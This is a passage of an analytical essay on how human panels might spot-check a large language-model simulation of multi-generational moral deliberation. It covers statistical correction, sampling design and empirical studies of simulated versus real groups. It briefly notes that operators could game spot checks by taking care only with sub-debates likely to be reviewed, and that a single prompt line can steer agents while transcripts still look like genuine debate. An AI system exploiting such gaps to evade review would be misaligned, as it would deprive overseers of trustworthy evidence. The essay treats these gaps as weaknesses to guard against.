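The best-known calibration method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a large number of predictions with a small number of trusted measurements, and makes no assumptions about how good the predictions are. For an average, the estimate is

human average ≈ (simulator's average over all sub-debates) + (average of human minus simulator in the sample)

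Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

To apply it to the verdict, the checkers draw all 300 sub-debates from the last generation, where every group answers the original question. A finding counts as 1 if it favours the handover and 0 if it doesn't. The simulator's average over all 25,000 is 0.58. Suppose the 300 comparisons come out like this:

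| | Human panel in favour | Human panel against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated group in favour | 127 | 47 |
| Simulated group against | 17 | 109 |

Human minus simulator is −1 in 47 cases, +1 in 17 and 0 in the rest. The mean gap is (17 − 47)/300 = −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The corrected estimate is 0.58 − 0.10 = 0.48, and the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.45/√300 = 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.53. (The formula also has a term for chance variation in the simulator's own average, but with 25,000 sub-debates it is negligible.)

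The table has 64 mismatches, or 21%, so the simulator would pass a test of its mismatch rate. But 47 of them go in one direction and 17 in the other. A faithful simulator would have about 32 in each direction, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples. Checkers who looked only at how often the simulator disagreed with people would miss a bias large enough to have created the majority.

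The interval clearly excludes 58%, but it includes values on both sides of one half, so it doesn't show which side has the majority. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human measurements a study needs, and points out that researchers who treat predictions as measurements will plan samples that are too small. If the true figure is 48%, showing that it is below half would take about 4,000 panels, or 48,000 people.

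Averaging the human panels' findings also gives 144/300 = 0.48, but the correction helps when the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the lottery picked a sample in which 62% of the simulated findings favoured the handover and human panels favoured it in 52%. Averaging the panels' findings would then show a narrow majority for the handover. The gap is still −0.10, so the corrected estimate stays at 0.48.

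This benefit is small. In the example, the correction reduces the margin of error from 5.7 points to 5.1, which the checkers could also achieve with about 70 extra panels. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, from 0 to 1. In the example, the best weight would be about 0.6, which would reduce the margin to 4.6 points. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains in practice. In one study, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been.

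*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on questions from two large American surveys, using four language models that were small for the time. Estimates from simulated answers alone were off by 24% to 86% on average. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight on the predictions, the average error fell to around 5% or less. Giving the predictions full weight, however, made the effective sample size about a third smaller than using the human answers alone. Poor predictions add noise, so checkers should tune the weight.

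The guarantee also depends on not training the simulator on the panels' findings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the predictor and to correct it makes the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow. Operators who want human debates for training must therefore collect them separately. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, most of the human answers were better used for correction than for training.

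Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure a model's bias might do just as well using the human data alone. For the average over the last generation, the human data alone would be almost as good. The simulator's main contribution is the briefings, which condense 39 generations of findings that no human group produced.

The corrected figure of 48% only estimates how many real panels would favour the handover *if they started from the briefings the simulator wrote*. Suppose that in generation 2 the simulated groups concluded that digital minds can suffer, where real groups would have called the question open. Real groups in generation 3 would then have read different briefings and perhaps argued about different things, and by generation 40 the debate might be unrecognisable. Drawing the sample from all 40 generations wouldn't solve this. The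 checkers would get an average of many local gaps, each measured from a starting point the simulator chose, and that average wouldn't show where a chain of real debates would have ended. Whether small local gaps stay small as generations build on one another is a separate mathematical question.

### Sampling influential sub-debates more heavily

Some findings matter much more than others. An early finding about whether digital minds can suffer may shape thousands of later briefings, while one from generation 39 may shape only a few. A uniform draw gives every finding the same chance of selection, so on average fewer than one draw in three would include any of the 1,000 most influential findings.

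The checkers could instead rank findings by how many later findings depend on them, directly or indirectly, and give 150 panels to the top 1,000 and 150 to the remaining 999,000. If 20 of the top 1,000 were wrong, and human panels never disagreed, this design would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20, compared with 0.6% for a uniform draw of 300.

To estimate anything about the whole record, the checkers then have to undo the imbalance. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called design-based supervised learning, which divides each result by the known probability that the draw would include it:

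average gap = (1/N) · Σ dᵢ/πᵢ

Here dᵢ is the gap for sub-debate i, πᵢ is its probability of selection, N is the number of sub-debates in the record, and the sum covers the sampled ones. A top finding has a probability of 0.15 and so stands for about seven sub-debates, while each of the others stands for 6,660. Leaving out the weights could seriously bias the estimate. If the mismatch rate were 35% among the top findings and 20% elsewhere, the unweighted sample rate would be 27.5%, compared with 20% for the whole record. Even with the weights, the margin of error on the overall mismatch rate grows from 4.5 points to 6.4, because only half of the panels now cover 99.9% of the record.

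Human disagreement is harder to deal with here, because the checkers now care about particular findings as well as averages. They might assign ten panels to each of 15 highly influential sub-debates. If nine of the ten panels on a sub-debate contradict the simulator, the reflection rests on an unusual finding. The simulator could still be faithful, since one human group in ten would have reached the same finding, and a human deliberation could have started from it too. But the checkers learn which parts of the argument depend on luck.

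If checkers favour influential findings, operators can also guess which sub-debates the panels will review and take care only with those, unless the checkers have confirmed that the declared model produced every transcript. Every sub-debate therefore needs some chance of selection. That chance shouldn't be too small, because a mismatch found in a sub-debate that was unlikely to be selected gets a very large weight and can distort the whole estimate.

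The ranking comes from the simulated record, so it can underrate objections that the simulation wrongly ignored. Suppose a simulated group in generation 5 raised a strong objection to the handover and later briefings ignored it, although real people would have argued about it for decades. The objection would have almost no influence in the record, so a draw based on influence would almost never select it. Checkers can partly compensate by asking people who oppose the verdict to nominate neglected findings for extra panels. They should report those panels separately, because the nominators choose findings for being unusual.

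## How closely simulated groups have matched real ones

Nobody has spot-checked a simulated long reflection, because nobody has run one. But several research teams have tried something similar on a small scale. They recreated the participants in past human discussions as agents (language models told to play a particular person), let the agents talk, and compared the results. In the two experiments closest to a spot check, the simulated groups' results differed from the human groups' by more than chance would explain.

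### Replaying a logic puzzle

One experiment uses the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. DeliData, a public collection, contains 500 group discussions of this puzzle by text chat. Each participant gave an answer alone before the discussion began.

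In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) set aside 100 of these groups and replayed them with one agent in place of each real participant. Each agent started from that person's own first answer and saw none of the human discussion. Without the human starting answers, a current model would just solve the puzzle, and the group would improve for reasons unrelated to discussion. Shao ran a DeepSeek model in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it replies.

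The main question was how often everyone in a group finished with the same answer, which is surprisingly awkward to measure in people. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, and their old answers stayed on file. If those answers count, only 24% of the human groups reached full consensus. If only people who posted count, 57% did. The agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every human spoke:

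| | Groups reaching full consensus |
| --- | --- |
| Humans | 51.1% |
| Agents, chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 95.6% |

With so few groups the gaps are uncertain, but their 95% intervals are above zero, at 19 to 49 points for the chat mode and 30 to 59 for the reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the comparison planned in advance, across all 100 groups, gave larger gaps, and one based only on answers that people had submitted gave almost the same gaps in 98 groups.

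If these rates held in a simulated reflection, real participants would leave some disagreement unresolved in about 12,200 of the 25,000 sub-debates in a generation. Simulated participants would do so in about 3,700, or in 1,100 if they used the reasoning mode. Later briefings would then present as settled thousands of questions that people would still be arguing about.

Agreement was also weak evidence that the agents were right. Shao disguised the puzzle by replacing the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, while keeping the logic the same. In the reasoning mode, 98.7% of groups still agreed unanimously, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12% on the original puzzle. Among human groups, 13% agreed on a wrong answer on the original. There are no human results for the disguised version, and its rule reads less naturally, so people might have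 done worse on it too.

When the agents couldn't see one another's messages, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so these agents had mostly been giving way to each other. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents could reach the same answer separately, probably because they were all the same model and it was good at solving the puzzle. Only 17% of the reasoning-mode agents kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion. Telling agents to stay in role reduced consensus somewhat, but reminding them of their first answer at every turn brought no further improvement.

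Comparing only outcomes can miss these differences. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same human discussions with groups of three agents, built from small open models, working on similar puzzles. As in the human groups, discussion often improved on the average member's first answer, and less often on the best member's. But the agents followed majorities more, settled earlier, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had chosen. Human groups took 28 turns on average and the agents between 5 and 13. A group in a simulated reflection could reach the right finding this way and still leave out a minority's objection that later generations would have taken up.

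### Rebuilding a real deliberative poll

A puzzle with a right answer is a poor stand-in for a moral or political question. The nearest thing to a test on such a question is a reconstruction of South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of citizens before and after they study an issue and discuss it. Of the panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at first, 59.3% after studying the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day session together.

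The organisers later released the first survey's individual records. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used them to build 498 agents for each of six models. Each agent had a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents took the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, took it again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. These are the percentages in favour of resuming, among those who took a side:

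| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, between 10 and 29 points away from the real panel. The panel had 471 members, so sampling error accounts for only four or five points. Nobody knows how far a second panel would have drifted from the first, since the country held only one, but it would have to have been a very different three days to produce gaps like these. (The models also all missed in the same direction, which is awkward for anyone hoping to treat agreement between models as evidence.)

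After reading the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were both within about four points of the panel. Both then moved 18 points during the discussion, while the real panel's overall split did not change. A checker who compared them with the panel only before the discussion would have thought both matched it well.

The six models evidently didn't use the panel's actual recommendation in the experiment, although all of them named it correctly when asked directly. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fictional plant name, no model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

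### Whether the agents were listening

Jang and colleagues tested whether the debate itself changed the agents' minds, using a control they call a sealed monologue. The same agent speaks for the same number of rounds but sees only its own earlier contributions and nothing from the other five. If the others' arguments caused the changes, the results should differ from those of the debate.

Debating with other agents had only a small effect on the simulated participants' views. In the Shin-Kori experiment, the final percentages after monologues were within three points of those after the debate for four of the six models, and within nine for all of them. In debates on other Korean policy questions, with three agents starting on each side, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model, compared with 39% to 44% in the monologues. The effect appeared mainly on the one question that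 really divided the simulated population.

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this. Two other language models rated how well the contributions justified their position, whether they considered the common good, and how respectful they were. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates on all three. On most measures, debates in which no agent changed its mind also scored about as well as the livelier ones, or better. A human reading one of these debates would see agents politely exchanging reasons, and might well conclude that the reasons had persuaded somebody.

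In another test, each agent read an argument against its current position. The argument stayed the same, but its label varied. Here are the percentages of agents that switched sides, for two of the models:

| Label on the argument | GPT-6-sol | DeepSeek-V4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own previous statement | 93 | 83 |
| No source given | 75 | 37 |
| An expert | 34 | 22 |
| Another participant | 18 | 10 |

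In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. This test had no human comparison group, and people, too, may discount what strangers tell them. The result in the top row is harder to imagine in people, because someone told that they had just made an argument against their own view would more likely object than change sides. The agents may be continuing in line with whatever text they appear to have written, although Jang and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism.

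The same tendency gives whoever writes the instructions a lot of power. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides over three rounds when the prompt didn't restate their starting position, but almost none did when it included a one-line reminder. Operators of a simulated reflection could therefore make the participants open-minded or stubborn with a single sentence, and either version would read like a reasonable debate. Evidence about a simulator is thus evidence about a model with a particular set of instructions, and a result obtained with one prompt can't be assumed to hold for another.

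### Getting the direction of an effect right

The simulations do better on less demanding tests. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of GPT-4o agents would respond to changes in a scenario as human groups had in earlier experiments on foreign-policy decisions. Those experiments included 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing from advisers, and the simulated groups had the same structures. Each experiment changed one detail of a scenario. For instance, some groups chose between responses to an epidemic described in terms of lives saved, while others chose between the same responses described in terms of lives lost.

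The effect went in the same direction for agents and people in five of six comparisons. On a stricter test that also compared whether each effect was statistically clear, the agents matched people in four of six. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because coin tosses would get at least five of six directions right 11% of the time. Agents disagreed within groups about as much as people did in the epidemic scenario when a leader decided, but their answers were too alike in the other two scenarios.

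A verdict, though, requires more than the direction of an effect. A simulator could correctly predict that people become more cautious about AI successors when a briefing dwells on what humans might lose, and still report 58% in favour where real panels would give 48%. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, which is much safer because the human experiments still decide the result. Statistically correcting their individual-level results gave only the usual small gain over using the human data alone.

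### Stronger reasoners as worse simulators

Andric (2026), in *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation*, argues that a more capable model can be a worse choice for simulating people. A simulator has to reproduce people who concede too late, misjudge their position or settle for something merely acceptable, while a model that is good at solving problems looks for the best move. This matters for a long reflection because operators would probably want the most capable model they could get.

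Andric ran 495 simulated negotiations about emergency power cuts or limits on financial trading. GPT-5.2 with its built-in reasoning on ended all 45 of its negotiations with an authority imposing a decision. With reasoning off and a short private notebook for tracking concessions and open issues, the same model reached a compromise in 25 of 45. When Andric combined the notebook with built-in reasoning in one of the scenarios, all 15 runs again ended in imposed decisions.

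This evidence is weaker than it first looks. GPT-5.2's runs also ended in 45 imposed decisions when it had neither reasoning nor a notebook, so reasoning can't be the only cause of the rigidity. More importantly, the experiment had no human groups for comparison. Andric judged the runs by whether they looked like plausible negotiations, and a notebook with a space for concessions may nudge agents into making them. The experiment does show that the way a model reasons can decide the outcome of a negotiation, even when the facts and the parties stay the same.

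Shao's replay, which did have a human benchmark, supports this. The reasoning mode was further from the human consensus rate than the chat mode. A smaller open model, Qwen3-14B, was closer than either when Shao replayed all 100 groups, though its simulated groups still agreed far too often.

Reasoning models may be suitable simulators because the participants in a long reflection are supposed to think harder than strangers in a chat room. A simulator that matched the chat room perfectly might therefore be the wrong one. But the operators would need evidence about how people reason when they have years to do it, and a model's success at logic puzzles isn't evidence of that.

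### Why accurate individuals don't add up to accurate groups

Advocates of simulation usually cite results for individuals, which are much better. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. In a widely quoted result from an earlier version of the study, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

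In the revised version, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Agents given the interviews matched people's answers 69.4% of the time, agents given the interviews and other survey answers 72.8%, and a model trained on other participants' answers 75.2%. These are good results, but the "85%" figure is a little flattering. Always picking the most popular answer would be right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

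Models also predict the results of many published experiments well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Hullman and colleagues report that in a different set of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

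None of this is much evidence about groups. One reason is that a group's finding magnifies small individual errors that lean the same way. Suppose people are evenly split on a proposal, and a simulator gets every supporter right but turns one opponent in five into a supporter. It is right about 90% of individuals, which is better than any of the agents in Park's study, but it shows 60% support. If panels of 12 need seven votes to approve the proposal and members vote without discussion, real panels would approve it 39% of the time and simulated panels 67% of the time, so a ten-point error in support becomes a 28-point error in the findings.

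Errors in simulating individuals seem to tend in the same direction. Even when built from interviews and surveys, the agents in Park's study varied less than the real participants, and their opinions on different issues were more strongly correlated. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person well and still misrepresent the population.

Surveys also don't test how people respond to one another. Knowing what someone thinks about nuclear power doesn't tell you what she will do when four of the other five people in the room disagree, or when the one who agrees with her argues badly. The replications suggest that this is hard to simulate, because models are noticeably worse at interaction effects, where one factor's influence depends on another, as when an argument persuades older people but not younger ones. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*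 (2024) reports that models reproduced 76% of main effects from published media studies but only 27% of interaction effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a smaller gap, with 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions. Interaction effects are also harder to replicate with human participants, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models. But it still matters for simulating a discussion, which involves many interaction effects, because the force of an argument depends on who makes it, who hears it and what has already been said.

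### Replies, and a simulation that did better

Defenders of simulation can fairly object that most of these agents knew very little about the people they were playing. The Shin-Kori agents had five facts each, and Shao's had an answer to a puzzle. Interviewing each person for two hours might make a big difference. In Park's study, interviews and surveys together removed about half of the typical distortion. The agents still exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, however, and did no better at predicting choices in games played for money. Park and colleagues also tested each agent alone, so their study doesn't show whether such agents would argue like the people they represent.

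Jang and colleagues did try giving each Shin-Kori agent the most relevant fact, its respondent's real first answer. This raised the final figures to between 43% and 54% across the models, still below the panel's 59.2%. Most of the improvement came from agents taking whichever side the prompt gave them, which prevents changes of opinion instead of simulating them.

The simulated discussions were also much less thorough than the real one. The Shin-Kori panel had three days, with expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents had three short turns each. Perhaps an expert's answer on the second day kept some people from switching. But one would expect a less thorough discussion to change fewer minds, and the overall split moved far more with GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash than it did in the panel.

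I think the strongest objection is that researchers have tried too few kinds of question, because the errors don't always go in the same direction. Shao also replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. The discussion involved only five groups and 20 people, so this is closer to an anecdote than a finding. If it holds up, however, checkers couldn't assume that simulated groups agree too much and discount their findings accordingly, especially on ethical questions.

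The best reason for optimism comes from training models on real discussions. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected conversations from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four, on 107 contested topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote short posts, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and rated their agreement again. The researchers then built an agent for each person and compared how much the opinions in each group drew together, measured by the fall in their standard deviation:

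| | Private opinions | Public posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human groups | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human discussions | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The untrained agents' private opinions converged more than three times as much as people's. After training, the model came close to the human figures on groups it had never seen, and two other small models improved similarly, including on new topics. One participant deeply distrusted mainstream news throughout. The untrained agent playing this person announced that its view had changed and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained agent's position stayed the same.

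So excessive agreement can be at least partly fixed, even without an especially powerful model. Other training results support this. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a model that matched human answers in unseen studies 26% better after it was trained on people's responses in experiments. The paper also reports that its own simulator got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time in opinion surveys, whereas Jang and colleagues' untrained personas did no better than chance in Korean opinion surveys.

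Chuang and colleagues' trained agents still made mistakes about whose opinions changed and by how much, especially for private opinions. Their errors were larger when they continued from their own earlier messages than when they continued from human ones, and in a simulated reflection the simulator writes nearly everything a participant reads. The human sessions lasted at most half an hour, whereas a sub-debate might represent a week of discussion.

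## Sub-debates that no present-day panel could hold

In sub-debate 731,904 of the example run, which belongs to generation 30, participants must decide whether four digital minds that merge into one should keep four votes. Their briefing relies on a theory of personal identity that groups worked out in generation 17, and treats it as settled that one mind can own part of another. Twelve volunteers recruited today could read the briefing in an hour, but they would have to learn strange definitions for ideas that the simulated participants have known since childhood.

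Most sub-debates in a random sample are like this one. If checkers draw 300 from the whole record, only seven or eight will come from generation 1, whose participants start from present-day opinion, and about 225 will come from generation 11 or later. The corrected figure of 48% comes from 300 panels that all worked from generation-40 briefings.

Let S be the share of simulated groups in favour of a proposal, T the share of today's panels in favour after reading the same briefings, and F the share among people who really had grown up with the earlier findings. The simulator is faithful if S equals F, and

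S − F = (S − T) + (T − F)

Panels measure the first bracket, but nobody can measure the second. In the example, S is 58% and T is 48%. If F were also 58%, the simulator would be right, but comparing it with the panels would make it look ten points off. A simulator could also portray present-day people using futuristic vocabulary. S would then equal T, so the simulator would pass every spot check while missing the whole effect of 290 years of argument.

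The second bracket could be very large. In the General Social Survey (question code *homosex*), 11% of Americans who gave an opinion in 1973 said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all", and 57% did in 2018. Someone in 1973 who perfectly predicted the 2018 result would almost certainly have failed a check against 1973 panels, however well the panels were briefed.

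### Briefing and tutoring today's people

A panel given only a briefing can test whether people today would reach a particular conclusion from the findings in it. This is useful when a late sub-debate is mostly inference. For example, volunteers can work out whether a voting rule follows from two principles even if they hold neither. They are much less useful when the answer depends on what seems obvious, as it does for the question of how much a merged mind's distress should count.

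Checkers can get some idea of which case they are in by privately asking panellists which premises they reject. If mismatches with the simulator occur mainly on panels that rejected the premises, the choice of panellists is a more likely cause than the simulator. Checkers could also assign most of their panels to the first few generations, where T and F should still be close, and report results from later generations separately. But good early results don't show that the simulation is still faithful at generation 30. Hullman and colleagues object for the same reason to validating a model on some tasks and then trusting it on others.

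Longer preparation might bring T closer to F. Volunteers could spend six months studying the simulated history and living by its rules among themselves. But the simulator wrote that history, so after six months of the simulator's arguments, they may agree with its next finding because they absorbed the conclusion from the course, even if the course never stated it.

A control would help a little. The checkers could tutor other panels on an altered history in which generation 12 reached the opposite finding. If each set of panels endorses whatever its own history leads to, agreement with the simulator is poor evidence that real people would have produced that history. That result wouldn't show that the simulator is wrong, though, because people who grow up with a set of conclusions absorb them too, and from outside this looks much the same as being taught them. Also, anyone willing to give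 up six months for this is probably unusual in other ways.

### Chains of human groups

In a chain, one human group holds a sub-debate from generation 1 and writes notes for a second group, which uses them instead of the simulator's briefing and writes notes for a third, and so on. Unlike spot checks, this tests what people choose to pass on. The checkers' 300 panels could form 60 chains of five groups, covering the first 50 of the 400 years. But even the fifth group would be present-day people who had read some notes.

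The research organisation Ought tried an extreme version of this with programmers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns. Each player took over the previous player's notes and code without having seen any of the earlier work. The problems would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. In 48 hours of work, or about 288 turns, the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

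One failure especially relevant to a reflection occurred on the problem with the longest chain, where 41 players made substantial progress but one wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Another player recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Progress came more easily when an earlier player had left a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

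Goldhaber and Evans rightly draw only weak conclusions, because the players were inexperienced, many problems got only a few turns, and there was no proper comparison with people working alone. Groups with a week for each sub-debate would also have far more time to question what they inherited. But the experiment does suggest that checkers should look for early mistakes that persist along a chain. If human groups keep an early mistake for five links, the groups in a faithful simulation should often keep such mistakes too. A simulator whose groups always catch them is unfaithful because its groups perform better than human ones.

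### Splitting the work into small tasks

A more radical remedy is to design a reflection that never needs participants from the future. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a person called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine gives the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but thought it had plenty of problems.

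The tree is useful only if each Hugh passes on easier questions than the one he received. A Hugh who can't prove a theorem might see that it would follow from three lemmas, and ask about each one separately. The copies below him do the same until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. If some chain of questions never ends, the definition doesn't determine a single answer. A commenter gave the example of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it, and Christiano agreed that ruling out such solutions would take work.

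This approach is attractive for checking because every copy is a present-day person with limited time. Ought built a research programme on the idea, which its *Factored Cognition* defines as solving hard problems through small, mostly context-free contributions from people who don't know the big picture. Checkers could give any of these contributions to a volunteer.

It is much less clear how far such a tree could get. A commenter asked Christiano about ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions to delegate. Christiano guessed that they might go from knowing no calculus to general relativity if they could also pass along references to material without reading it all, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years,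 13 times as much as the example run. Even so, nobody in it would know more than they could learn in a day.

Ought (2020) tested a small part of the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, while a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all of its steps passed, and claims had about four steps on average.

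With the best settings, this procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and accuracy fell to 59% or 55% with other reasonable ones. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw only the supporting quotations, in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", so they couldn't tell that the reviewer was mocking immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review and wouldn't fit into a short rebuttal. Judges also missed cases where each subclaim looked fine but the subclaims together didn't support the conclusion. If judges make these mistakes about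 a page on a film, they will surely make them about a sub-debate whose finding depends on a week of discussion.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would change what the verdict means. In a long reflection, people grow up with new concepts and notice things their grandparents could not, whereas HCH uses the same person, Hugh, at every level. Operators could declare HCH as their deliberation, and panels could then properly test whether the simulator follows it. But the verdict would be what a present-day person would conclude with an enormous amount of help, and no longer a prediction of where future generations would end up. Someone who distrusts cultural drift might prefer that, but they would be choosing a different reflection instead of checking the original one.

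### Models that stop at a date

The only people known to have held moral assumptions very different from ours, and to have left a record, lived in the past. This suggests a backtest in which researchers give a simulator what people knew at some date, let it run forward, and compare its findings with what those people's descendants came to think.

This test isn't valid for a modern language model, because the model's training data describes the outcome. Its apparent predictions may be memorised facts, a problem that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call lookahead bias in *A Language Model from 1913*. Telling the model to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't solve this. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the later events are connected to the question only through cause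 and effect.

The alternative is to train a model from scratch only on old text. Luo and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931. It is the largest model either team describes. Other researchers have extended the approach beyond English, for example with *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese.

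Later knowledge still gets into models trained on old text. An old book may carry a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. An early version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later knowledge can also enter through the training that turns a raw model into a conversation partner. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies, and after this training an early version replied in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only replies whose words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of function words. But a modern model still wrote the questions in their smaller training set.

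To test a cutoff, researchers measure how poorly the model predicts descriptions of dated events, in bits per byte of text. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The date-limited models did worse on events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's scores stayed fairly flat. This is a good test for knowledge of wars and inventions, but it would be less sensitive to moral leakage, for instance from a preface in which an editor apologises for the author's views on race.

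Work on moral questions has hardly begun. *ProgressGym* (Qiu et al., 2024) assembled nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models, and set a benchmark task of anticipating moral progress. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either talkie or a modern model, and found that talkie did more to reduce participants' tendency to think people were more moral in the past. The study measured the effect on people alive now, and they note that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. None of these projects had a group of date-limited agents deliberate forward and then compared the result with later opinion.

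The models available for such a backtest are weak. On a standard set of school science questions, talkie scores 56% and the 1913 model 43%, compared with 77% for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. Yakura and colleagues kept the main task in their experiment short partly because talkie loses coherence in long conversations, and a sub-debate is a long conversation. Operators would run the real reflection on a far stronger model, so the backtest would be checking a different simulator. More training text would narrow the gap, but Levine and colleagues estimate that the text they could collect would support a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which is years behind current systems.

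The choice of questions can also give away the answer. If a tester picks slavery, votes for women and same-sex relations, all cases where opinion became more liberal, a simulator that always predicts liberalisation would do very well. The test also needs views that did not change. For example, *Sexual morality*, an analysis of General Social Survey data on Allen Downey's website, shows that nearly all Americans thought extramarital sex was wrong in the 1970s and nearly all still do.

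### Forecasting survey answers

A cheaper backtest uses an ordinary model and an outcome more recent than its training data. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, used the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, with questions on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and whether people can be trusted. In the version reported in *Simulating Values*, a chapter of Ghenis's book, GPT-4o received each question's results up to 2021 and predicted the result for 2024. These are the average errors over 17 questions:

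| Method | Mean error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 |
| Extending the past trend in a straight line | 7.2 |
| Average of all past years | 10.6 |

The chapter describes this as a 2.2-fold improvement over extrapolation, but 2.2 is the ratio to the historical average, which is a very poor forecast for anything with a trend. The improvement over the straight-line forecast is 1.5-fold.

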